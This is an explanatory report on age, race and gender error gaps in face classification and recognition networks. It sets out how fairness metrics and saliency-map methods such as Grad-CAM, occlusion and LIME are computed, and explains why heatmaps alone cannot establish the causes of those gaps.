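# Age and race bias in face classifiers: what saliency maps show about its sources

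## Face classifiers, group differences and the question saliency maps are asked to answer

A face classifier is a neural network that assigns an image of a face to a category, such as a gender, an age band, an expression, or one name from a fixed list of people. A face recognition network turns a face into a list of numbers, so that software can compare two photographs and estimate whether they show the same person. Both kinds of network make more mistakes on some racial and age groups than on others. The error gap is the difference in error rate between two groups on the same task.

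Several research teams have used saliency maps to look for the cause of a measured gap between groups. These maps are heatmaps over an image that show how much each part influenced the network's output. If they highlight the eyes for one group and the nose for another, the network may be making errors on one of the groups because it uses a poor region of the face, but heatmaps alone cannot show that this is the cause.

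### From pixels to a score

A computer represents a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high as a grid of about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green, blue). Most studies on this subject use convolutional networks, which pass the grid through a stack of layers. In each convolutional layer, small filters slide across the grid. Each filter is a grid of weights, often 3 × 3. At every position, it multiplies the numbers underneath by its weights and adds up the products. The result is a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern.

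One early filter might respond to edges running from dark to light. A layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, each producing one feature map, and the next layer slides its own filters over the whole stack of maps. The network also shrinks the maps between some layers, so deeper maps are coarser, but each cell in them draws on a wider patch of the face and can respond to something like the corner of a mouth. The network learns these filters during training, which adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the errors fall.

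The final convolutional layer matters most here, because many face studies take their heatmaps from it. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, this layer turns a 224-pixel image into 2,048 feature maps of only 7 × 7 cells, so one cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. ResNet-50 then averages each map into a single number, which throws away the information about where on the face anything was. The class score for category $c$ is a weighted sum of those averages:

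$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,a_k + b_c$$

Here $a_k$ is the average of feature map $k$, $w_{ck}$ is the learned weight of that map for category $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The classifier outputs the category with the highest score.

A classifier with two categories needs only one score. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) used an IBM service that returned a number between 0 and 1 for "male" and counted anything under 0.5 as female. Two photographs of women scoring 0.48 and 0.02 would both be classified correctly. Part of a face can therefore change the score considerably without changing the answer, and a heatmap shows the effect on the score.

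A face recognition network stops one step earlier and outputs the list of numbers. Muthukumar and colleagues extracted 256 numbers per face from one network and 128 from another. To compare two faces, software typically calculates the cosine of the angle between their lists and reports a match if it exceeds a threshold. Developers often train such a network as an identity classifier and discard the class scores afterwards, which is why heatmap methods built around class scores are also used in recognition research.

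### A saliency map in its simplest form

Suppose a gender classifier gives a woman's photograph a "male" score of 0.10. A researcher covers her ear with a grey square and runs the classifier again, and the score rises to 0.11. With the square over her mouth, the score is 0.45. The researcher repeats this for every position and colours each one by how much the score changed. These numbers are invented, but the procedure is standard, and *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes it as occlusion sensitivity analysis. Other methods calculate influence from inside the network. For instance, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) ranks pixels by how strongly a small change in each would shift the class score.

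In the invented example, the mouth is the focus region, the part of the face where the map has its highest values. The map doesn't show whether the mouth mattered because of lipstick, shape, a smile or just brightness. It also doesn't show errors. At 0.45 the classifier still outputs "female".

### Gender Shades and the search for a cause

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered in spring 2017. Existing test sets were poorly suited to comparing groups because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. They therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The three products had respectable accuracy over the whole set, from 87.9% to 93.7%, but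 their error rates were much higher for some groups than for others.

| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the benchmark but accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors. Face++ performed best on darker-skinned men, so skin colour alone does not easily explain its errors.

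Photo quality was an obvious possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. So Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the 437 South Africans, who included both darker- and lighter-skinned people and whose portraits had the most consistent lighting and pose. They found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors in that subset were on darker-skinned women, who were misclassified 23.8% of the time. Buolamwini and Gebru still left open whether skin itself was the cause. They suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs.

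Muthukumar and colleagues, most of them at IBM, took up that suggestion within the year. They recoloured the skin in a close copy of the benchmark, and IBM's scores hardly changed. They also cropped out the hair, but classifiers working from the cropped faces still did worst on darker-skinned women. They then suspected the lips, eyes and cheeks. This made it a question about parts of the face, the kind saliency maps seem designed for.

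The gap was not limited to gender classification. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) tested whether four commercial recognition services could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Average accuracy was 90.3% on pairs of White faces and 81.9% on pairs of Black faces, so the error rate was nearly twice as high for Black faces.

### Three claims that need separating

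Work on this subject tends to slide between three claims:

- The network makes more errors on one group than on another.
- The network relies on different regions of the face for the two groups.
- The network makes more errors on one group *because* it relies on different regions.

Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, found lower accuracy on unfamiliar races and different focus regions in networks trained on one race. They wrote that these differences suggest that networks encode race-specific information, "thereby resulting in an own-race bias". This is a causal claim, and comparing accuracy figures with heatmaps cannot establish it, because accuracy and focus regions can both differ between the same two groups without being related.

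A face classifier's error rate can differ between groups even when its saliency maps are similar. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) reports on three networks that recognise facial expressions. All three did much worse on elderly faces for some expressions, yet the salient regions varied little between age groups. They varied a lot between expressions, but fear and surprise produced very similar maps, especially on children's faces, which the paper suggests may be why the networks confuse the two. Because one study explains errors by a difference between maps and another by a similarity, such explanations need to be tested with evidence other than the maps.

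A network can also focus on different parts of the face for different groups without a clear effect on its errors. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) examines a network trained to predict whether annotators had labelled a celebrity "attractive". The averaged maps highlighted the forehead and mouth for young men, but mainly the upper forehead for older men. Whether this put older men at a disadvantage depends on the measure. They had the highest accuracy of the four groups, 92%, but also the lowest average precision (a measure of how well the scores rank the positive cases above the rest), at 0.40. Average precision also varies with how common the "attractive" label is in a group.

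Some accuracy gaps come from the photographs. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) found that three face recognition networks were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and traced the gap to greater variation in hairstyle within that group. A network could rely on the hairline equally for everyone, with identical saliency maps for both groups, and still fail more often on people whose hair changes between photographs. Age can also be too broad a description of what lowers a model's score. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five expression recognition models on children, and they scored 0.46 on open-mouthed faces and 0.69 on closed-mouthed ones. Part of that difference came from the mix of expressions, but a difference of 0.10 to 0.21 remained after correcting for it.

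A hidden third factor could cause both the error gap and the difference in focus. If some portraits are so dim that the eyes are barely visible, for example, the network's output depends more on the mouth, and errors increase because the whole image carries less information. Forcing the network to rely on the eyes again would cause even more errors. To support the causal claim, a researcher has to change either the face or what the network relies on and see whether the errors change too. The sections below test whether a difference in focus leads to a difference in errors.

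### What the group labels mean

Every comparison of groups depends on labels, and in most face datasets someone other than the person pictured assigned them by appearance. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that such labels record race as the annotator perceives it. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) had three crowd workers judge the race of each face and accepted an answer when two agreed. They then rechecked by hand the images for which a trained model's prediction differed from the label. Wang and colleagues selected Asian and Indian celebrities by recorded nationality but used the Face++ classifier to select Caucasians and Africans, checking some doubtful cases by eye. Face++ was also one of the four services they tested, so a system being audited helped define the groups used in the audit. For the BFW dataset, *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced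 Faces in the Wild* (2021) describes running classifiers first on names and then on faces, with four experts validating the result.

To test whether datasets label race consistently, Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained a separate network on the race labels of each of four datasets and compared their predictions on the same faces. The network trained on BFW matched 90.3% of the labels on BFW faces held back from training, but only 64.1% of FairFace's labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the four networks averaged 0.78 on faces labelled Black, 0.73 on Asian, 0.645 on South Asian and 0.615 on White.

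The high agreement on Black faces is only limited reassurance, because Khan and Fu attribute it to datasets that share a narrow definition of who is Black. Agreement was 0.89 on photographs of Gambians and 0.58 on photographs of Ethiopians. Each sample had fewer than fifty faces, so the exact values deserve little weight. Still, two heatmaps averaged over "White" faces from two datasets may describe rather different sets of people.

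Buolamwini and Gebru avoided race labels for reasons like these and instead used skin type, measured on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification from dermatology. A dermatologist gave the definitive labels. They called types I to III lighter and IV to VI darker. The scale is coarse, and three of its six steps can apply to people whom others perceive as White. Kärkkäinen and Joo object that measured skin colour changes with the lighting, varies widely within a group, and does not distinguish East Asian faces from White ones. The last objection is the most serious for the study of focus regions, because skin type carries no direct information about the shape of an eye or a jaw, whereas race labels carry some, mixed with everything else an annotator noticed.

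Age labels are often guesses too. In FairFace, crowd workers estimated each person's age group, from 0–2 years to 70 and over. Nagpal and colleagues used three groups (0–14, 15–32, and 33 and over), and the last includes both 35-year-olds and 80-year-olds, so it cannot isolate old age. Gender nearly always has only two labels. *Gender Shades* assigned them based on name, title and appearance, and none of the three companies documented whether its product was meant to detect sex or gender identity.

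The dataset from Xiang and colleagues is an exception to most of this. The 1,981 people in it consented to its use, and the primary subjects reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age. Disparities appeared there too, so careless labelling alone does not explain error gaps.

The vocabulary differs from study to study. *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models* (2022) uses "Black" for one of its datasets and "African" for the other, while Nagpal and colleagues write "Race-A" and "Race-B". *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) uses "black-annotated" as a reminder that outsiders chose the label. From here on, this report uses White, Black, Asian and Indian only for faces that a dataset labels that way. "White" covers Caucasian and Race-A, "Black" covers African and Race-B, and "Indian" covers South Asian. "Asian" means East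 Asian, together with Southeast Asian where a dataset merges the two. "Darker-skinned" and "lighter-skinned" refer only to skin type, and "women" and "men" refer only to the gender label. Age groups are given in years wherever a study reports them.

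## Measuring the error gap before looking at any map

A saliency map can only help explain an error gap that exists in the same network, on the same photographs. A gap measured on one set of photographs often doesn't hold on another. *Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Deep Age Estimation Models*, by Puc, Štruc and Grm, reports results for the same trained networks on two sets of photographs, APPA-REAL and UTKFace. On APPA-REAL, one network's age estimates were off by an average of 7.4 years for White faces and 8.7 for Black faces. On UTKFace, the same network was off by 9.8 years for White faces and 7.7 for Black faces. Saliency maps made from UTKFace therefore couldn't explain the gap on APPA-REAL, because the errors were larger for White faces on UTKFace and for Black faces on APPA-REAL.

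Puc and colleagues blamed differences in pose, lighting and image quality, along with inconsistent labels. APPA-REAL has no Indian category, for example, so its White group probably includes Indian faces.

Photographs lost during processing can also distort the gap, because they may come mostly from one group. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that one age estimator failed to process 4.3% of border-crossing photographs of people aged 18 to 24. The error rate has to be calculated from the remaining images, because only those have saliency maps.

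### The basic error measures

Per-group accuracy is the share of a group's images that the classifier labels correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these figures. It depends on how finely the researcher divides people. Without separate figures for women and men, for example, *Gender Shades* would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women.

A face recognition network can make two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs showing different people that the software accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second, so neither means much alone. Many papers therefore fix one and report the other, as the genuine acceptance rate at a fixed false acceptance rate. The researcher sets the threshold so that the software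 accepts, say, 0.1% of different-person pairs, and then reports the share of same-person pairs it accepts. That share is 1 minus the FNMR. (False acceptance rate is nearly a synonym for FMR; strict definitions differ in how they count failed captures.)

The two errors tend to have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend strongly on photo quality. They increase when dark skin is underexposed, fair skin is overexposed, or the camera isn't adjusted for a very tall or short person. False matches can differ between groups even in excellent photographs. This happens when a network generally gives higher similarity scores to pairs from one group, possibly because its training data included too few people from that group. A gap in FNMR is therefore a reason to check the photographs before interpreting any heatmap, while a gap in FMR is more likely to come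 from the network.

### A worked example: ArcFace on BFW

ArcFace r100 is a 100-layer recognition network whose average saliency maps look almost the same for all four racial groups in the BFW dataset. Its error rates do not. *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models* gives these figures at one shared threshold, chosen for an overall FMR of 0.001:

| Group | FMR | FNMR |
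|---|---|---|
| White | 0.0004 | 0.057 |
| Indian | 0.0021 | 0.105 |
| Black | 0.0018 | 0.109 |
| Asian | 0.0036 | 0.160 |

The paper condenses such tables into one number, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR):

$$\text{FDR}(\tau) = 1 - \big(\alpha\,A(\tau) + (1-\alpha)\,B(\tau)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold, $A$ is the largest difference in FMR between any two groups, $B$ is the largest difference in FNMR, and $\alpha$ sets how much each counts. A value of 1 means that all groups have identical error rates. With $\alpha = 0.5$:

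$$A = 0.0036 - 0.0004 = 0.0032, \qquad B = 0.160 - 0.057 = 0.103$$

$$\text{FDR} = 1 - (0.5 \times 0.0032 + 0.5 \times 0.103) \approx 0.947$$

The published value is 0.946, and rounding in the group rates can account for the difference.

The network falsely matches Asian pairs nine times as often as White pairs, yet its score of 0.946 looks close to perfect. The disparity barely affects the score because false match rates are small numbers. The FMR gap lowers the score by only 0.0016, while the FNMR gap lowers it by 0.0515. At a stricter threshold, set for an overall FMR of 0.0001, the ratio between Asian and White pairs grows to about 39, but the FDR only falls to 0.942.

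Small false match rates matter a great deal when software searches a database. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), gives the standard estimate of the chance that a search of $N$ people returns at least one wrong person, which is $1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$. At the rates above, searching a database of 100 people from the searched person's own group has about a 4% chance of doing so for a White person and 30% for an Asian person. Some search software doesn't follow this formula, but these figures show why equal weights need defending.

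Using a shared threshold is also a choice. At the stricter threshold, the FMR for Asian pairs falls to 0.00039, almost the same as the rate for White pairs at the original threshold. At these nearly equal FMRs, the network accepts 94.3% of genuine White pairs and 79.5% of genuine Asian pairs, a gap of 15 percentage points, compared with 10 at the shared threshold. Setting thresholds separately for each group removes the FMR gap by construction, so studies that do this have to report it.

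### High accuracy and low average precision at once

Classifiers have a similar problem when a label is common in one group and rare in another. Suppose a network predicts some yes/no label for two groups of 100 people (all the counts are invented):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the label | 50 | 5 |
| Of these, network outputs "yes" | 40 | 0 |
| People without the label, network outputs "yes" | 10 | 0 |
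| Accuracy | 80% | 95% |
| Average precision | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The network outputs "no" for everyone in group B and is right 95 times out of 100. By accuracy, group A is worse off.

Average precision measures how well the scores rank people, without using the yes/no cut-off. The researcher sorts a group from highest score to lowest and, at each person who has the label, calculates what share of the people so far have it. The average of those shares is the average precision. If group B's five people with the label sit at ranks 2, 5, 10, 16 and 25, the shares are 1/2, 2/5, 3/10, 4/16 and 5/25, which average 0.33. If group A's list starts with 40 people who have the label, then 20 who don't, then the other 10 who do, the average precision is 0.94. Group B is worse off by this measure, much like the older men in the 2026 CelebA audit.

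Even that conclusion is uncertain. A random ranking would score about 0.50 in group A and 0.05 in group B, so the network beats chance by a much larger factor in group B. Both summaries are correct, but a heatmap study that reports only one can make either group look disadvantaged, depending on which it chooses. The counts are more useful. The network missed 10 of the 50 people in group A who had the label, and all five in group B.

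### What the common test sets balance

Most studies in this field use one of six collections of face photographs. "Balanced" usually means that a collection has equal numbers of people or images in each group, but the term gives little information about the photographs themselves.

| Test set | What it balances | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| PPB (Pilot Parliaments Benchmark) | Gender and skin type, roughly | Resolution and pose differ by country, and so does skin type |
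| RFW (Racial Faces in-the-Wild) | Four racial groups, each with about 3,000 people and 6,000 test pairs | Gender (there are no labels for it), age, photo conditions |
| BFW (Balanced Faces in the Wild) | Four racial groups by two genders, each with 100 people and 25 images per person | Age, photo conditions |
| FairFace | Race, roughly | Photo conditions; age labels are guesses |
| MORPH II | Nothing by number, but all images are mugshots with similar pose and expression | Race, gender and age are all uneven |
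| CelebA | Nothing | Race (no labels), age, make-up, styling, photo conditions |

MORPH II has the most uniform photographs, but its groups are among the most uneven in size and gender balance. *Hierarchical Attention-based Age Estimation and Bias Estimation* (Hiba and Keller, 2021) lists 42,589 images of Black people, 10,559 of White people and only 154 of Asian people. Women appear in 14% of the Black images and 25% of the White ones, so comparing Black and White faces is partly a comparison of men and women unless the researcher first matches the groups on gender.

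Hiba and Keller also warn against splitting this dataset at random. It contains several photographs of most people, so a random split can put the same person, at the same age, in both the training and the test images. A network can then score well by recognising people whose age it has already seen. Heatmaps from such a network might show how it recognises individuals and reveal little about how it estimates age. Keeping all of each person's photographs on one side of the split avoids this problem.

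### How certain a gap is in a small group

An error rate from a limited number of faces is an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates compatible with it. For an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent faces, the usual approximation is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

PPB includes about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate on them is 20.8%, with an interval of roughly 16% to 26%. Even the low end is far above the 1.7% error rate for lighter-skinned women, so the gap is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

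Other gaps are much less certain. On RFW, at the threshold labelled 0.001, ArcFace r100 has an FNMR of 0.5% for White faces and 0.2% for Black faces, the reverse of the order on BFW. Each figure comes from 3,000 genuine pairs, so the difference is about 15 failures against 6. The intervals, roughly 0.3–0.8% and 0.1–0.4%, overlap. *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models* also treats the RFW figures as less reliable because there are fewer genuine pairs. The reversal could be due to chance, so it would be a mistake to look for its cause in a heatmap.

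BFW's 240,000 genuine pairs come from only 800 people, since 25 photographs of one person make 300 pairs. If someone's photographs are consistently poor, that person can add dozens of failures to a group's total. The formula above assumes independent observations, so it would give intervals that are far too narrow. A better method is to draw random samples of *people*, with repeats, recalculate the gap for each sample, and see how much it varies.

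The formula also fails when there are no errors, because the interval shrinks to zero width. Several age estimators in the NIST tests have an error rate of "0.000 ± 0.000" for East European men aged 17. If a group has 300 faces and no errors, a true rate of up to about 1% is still plausible.

### How large the gaps are now

In 2019, NIST found that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. False match rates were higher for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young, though this varied a lot between algorithms. Recognition has improved greatly since then, but Grother reports that the false match rates of most algorithms submitted to NIST still depend on demographics.

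His main example, from June 2026, is an algorithm that Innovatrics released in March 2023. NIST set one threshold for everyone, at a nominal FMR of 1 in 33,000, and compared people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. The FMR was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest, but the groups differ in sex, age and country, so neither race nor age alone can account for the ratio. Some Chinese algorithms have low FMRs on Chinese faces, which suggests that these gaps depend on how developers build and train a network.

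Missed matches also vary with age. Grother reports results for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm that searched a database of 1.6 million people. When the database photograph showed a young teenager and the search photograph was ten years newer, the algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. It did best on people aged 30 to 60. Much of this gap probably arises because faces changed between the two photographs, which a saliency map of either photograph alone would not show.

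Age estimators need different measures, most commonly mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are off in either direction. Guest, Lievens and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Age Estimation*, recommend also using the average signed error to detect systematic over- or underestimation. If software overestimates one group's ages by three years and underestimates another's by three years, both groups have the same mean absolute error, but teenagers in the first group will pass age checks more often.

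On one set of visa photographs, the lowest average error in age estimates fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. The networks that Puc and colleagues tested were off by about seven years, so their race results are mostly of historical interest.

For age checks, Hanaoka and colleagues use a "Challenge 25" rule: the software accepts anyone it estimates to be 25 or older, and everyone else has to show proof of age. A false positive is an under-age person whom it accepts. These are the rates for 17-year-old men by region of birth, from the August 2025 update:

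| Algorithm | East Europe | East Asia | South-East Asia | South Asia | East Africa | West Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula 000 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Dermalog 002 | 6% | 5% | 8% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 6% | 36% | 28% | 20% | 76% | 84% |
| Neurotechnology 001 | 6% | 37% | 26% | 20% | 12% | 10% |

Neurotechnology's first entry accepted 84% of West African 17-year-olds, and its second accepted 10%. The worst-served group also changed, to East Asian men, so heatmaps from the first version would be a poor guide to errors in the second. Dermalog's rates look fairly even among men but not among women. For 17-year-old women, they were 11% for East Africa, 29% for East Asia and 31% for East Europe.

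Comparisons like these should also be between people of the same age. An estimator from the company ROC wrongly accepted 2.0% of 14-year-olds and 10.3% of 17-year-olds. Suppose four-fifths of one group are 14 and the rest are 17, with the proportions reversed in another group. The groups' overall error rates would be 3.7% and 8.6%, even if the software treated people of the same age identically.

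Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic disparities are falling among the latest algorithms in NIST's update of 15 May 2026. A new Dermalog entry had the lowest Challenge 25 false positive rate, at 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 percentage point.

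## Making a saliency map for one face

After measuring a gap between two groups, a researcher makes a saliency map for each photograph in both groups. Each map shows which parts of the photograph influenced one output of the network, such as the "female" score. Methods measure this influence differently, so two of them can highlight different parts of the same face without either being wrong. Some methods need the network's weights while others need only its scores, and making a map can take anywhere from one run of the network to thousands.

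### Input gradients and guided backpropagation

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each number in the image. Each slope is the rate at which the score would rise if that number rose slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* uses these slopes to approximate the class score near a photograph $I_0$ with a linear formula:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

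Each pixel has three slopes, one each for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest absolute value. Software calculates all the slopes in one backward pass, working layer by layer from the score to the image, as in training. This is fast but requires access to the classifier's weights. The map has the same resolution as the photograph but is usually speckled. Taking absolute values hides each slope's sign, so a bright pixel could mean that more light there raises the "female" score or that it lowers it.

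Slopes only describe the effect of tiny changes. If the mouth has already pushed a score close to its maximum, changing the mouth slightly may barely change the score, even though covering it would lower the score a lot.

Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass. Most convolutional networks replace negative values with zero between layers (an operation called ReLU), and an ordinary backward pass stops at any unit whose value was replaced. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) also stop it wherever the slope coming back is negative. Suppose four units had the values 1, 4, −2 and −1 before ReLU, and the slopes coming back to them from the next layer are 2, −1, 3 and −2. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 2, −1, 0 and 0, while guided backpropagation passes on 2, 0, 0 and 0. Springenberg and colleagues point out that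 the result is no longer a true gradient.

Sun, Teoh and Guerzhoy (2020), in *Salient Facial Features from Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, made saliency maps for a classifier trained to name 17 actors. They kept the brightest 5% of pixels, which picked out details such as laugh lines and forehead wrinkles. The actor's identity explained 92% of the variation between maps, but much of that could be because photographs of the same person look alike. More usefully, they also made maps of one photograph for two different names and subtracted one from the other. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, had found that guided backpropagation gives nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph containing both. A map that barely changes with the category mostly shows where the image has strong edges.

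### CAM, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) starts from the final convolutional layer. In a network like ResNet-50, the class score is a weighted sum of the averages of the feature maps. An average is a sum over positions divided by their number $Z$, so the order of the two sums can be swapped:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j) + b_c, \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{ck}\,A^k_{ij}$$

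$A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $M_c$ is the saliency map. The average of $M_c$ plus a constant equals the class score, so the map fully explains the score at this layer. CAM needs one run of the network and access to the feature maps and output weights.

Class activation mapping only works if the network averages its feature maps and then applies one output layer. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues rebuilt and retrained other networks to meet this requirement, which usually lowered accuracy by 1–2%. They also removed some layers so that the maps had 13 × 13 or 14 × 14 cells. For a study of an error gap, retraining is a bigger problem than the lost accuracy, because the maps come from a different network than the one whose errors the researcher measured.

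Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by calculating the weights from gradients. It takes the slope of the score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages these slopes to get one weight per map. Then it adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive values:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

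Here is the calculation for an invented network with two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. The top cells lie over the two eyes and the bottom cells over the two halves of the mouth and jaw. For the "female" score, the feature maps and their slopes are:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\4&2\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1&-0.3\\-0.4&-0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

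The average slopes are $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.25$, which gives

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}2&0.5\\-1&0.5\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{pmatrix}2&0.5\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Software then stretches this grid to the size of the photograph, and the left-hand eye becomes the focus region. The bottom-left cell counted against "female", but it looks the same on the finished map as a cell with no influence.

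Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its maps have the resolution of the chosen layer, which is 14 × 14 in some older networks and 7 × 7 in ResNet-50. At 7 × 7, a single cell may cover a whole eye in a tightly cropped photograph. Published heatmaps look smooth because the map has been stretched to the size of the photograph.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, objected to using gradients as weights. In one of their examples, the feature map with the highest Grad-CAM weight raised the score least when they showed the network only the region that map highlighted. Score-CAM therefore measures each map's effect directly. It stretches feature map $k$ to the size of the photograph, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the photograph by it, which darkens everything outside the map's active region. It then runs the network on the result and turns the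 scores of all these masked photographs into weights:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{\exp(S^c_k)}{\sum_m \exp(S^c_m)}$$

$S^c_k$ is the score with mask $k$ minus the score of a blank baseline image. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change this formula's result, because the same number is subtracted from every score. The weights are always positive, so a feature map that lowers the score still adds some brightness to the heatmap, though less of it. Score-CAM needs the feature maps but no gradients, and it runs the network once for each feature map. For ResNet-50, that means 2,048 runs to produce another 7 × 7 map.

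### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion, the grey-square method, requires no access to the inside of the network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to find which parts of a scene mattered for classification. For a patch around position $(i,j)$, the map's value is the drop in the confidence $\phi$ in category $c$:

$$S_{ij} = \phi(I,c) - \phi(I \odot B_{ij},\,c)$$

$B_{ij}$ is a mask that is 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies it with the photograph pixel by pixel. Suppose an expression classifier gives a face a confidence of 0.90 for "happy" (all the numbers are invented):

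| Covered part | Confidence | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Left eye | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Right eye | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Nose | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Mouth | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Chin | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Both eyes at once | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The mouth is clearly the focus region, and the chin counts slightly against "happy". The last row would not appear in a normal occlusion map, which covers one patch at a time. Covering one eye has little effect because the other supplies much the same information, but covering both lowers the confidence by 0.40. Faces are nearly symmetrical, so a one-patch map can seriously understate how much a network relies on the eyes.

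The amount of computation depends on how far the patch moves at each step. A 15-pixel patch on a 224-pixel photograph has 44,100 positions if it moves one pixel at a time, and 729 if it moves eight. Smaller patches give sharper maps but require smaller steps.

The colour of the patch matters too. Zhang and Günther (2026) point out in *FAME* that a black square has sharp edges, which the network may treat as features. They add that blurring may not solve the problem, because modern networks cope well with blurred images. A black square also contrasts more with light skin than with dark skin, so it could by itself produce a difference between racial groups' maps. Repeating the test with several fill colours would show whether this happens. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) instead replaces the grey fill with content from an image generator.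 The result looks more natural, but a generator trained mostly on young or White faces might fill the gap with features typical of those faces.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) covers several parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps for images:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
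2. Make many copies, each with a random set of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its confidence.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the confidence from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.

The fit chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

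Here $x$ is the original photograph, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ lists the copy's superpixels as 1 for visible or 0 for grey. The network's confidence is $f(z)$, $D$ is the distance between copy and original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Each superpixel's entry in $w$ is its value on the map. To keep the result readable, the method first selects a few superpixels and fits only those.

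In the "happy" example, a fit that included a constant and weighted all four combinations of covered and visible eyes equally would give the left eye 0.19 and the right eye 0.21. These add up to the full 0.40, which covering one patch at a time did not reveal.

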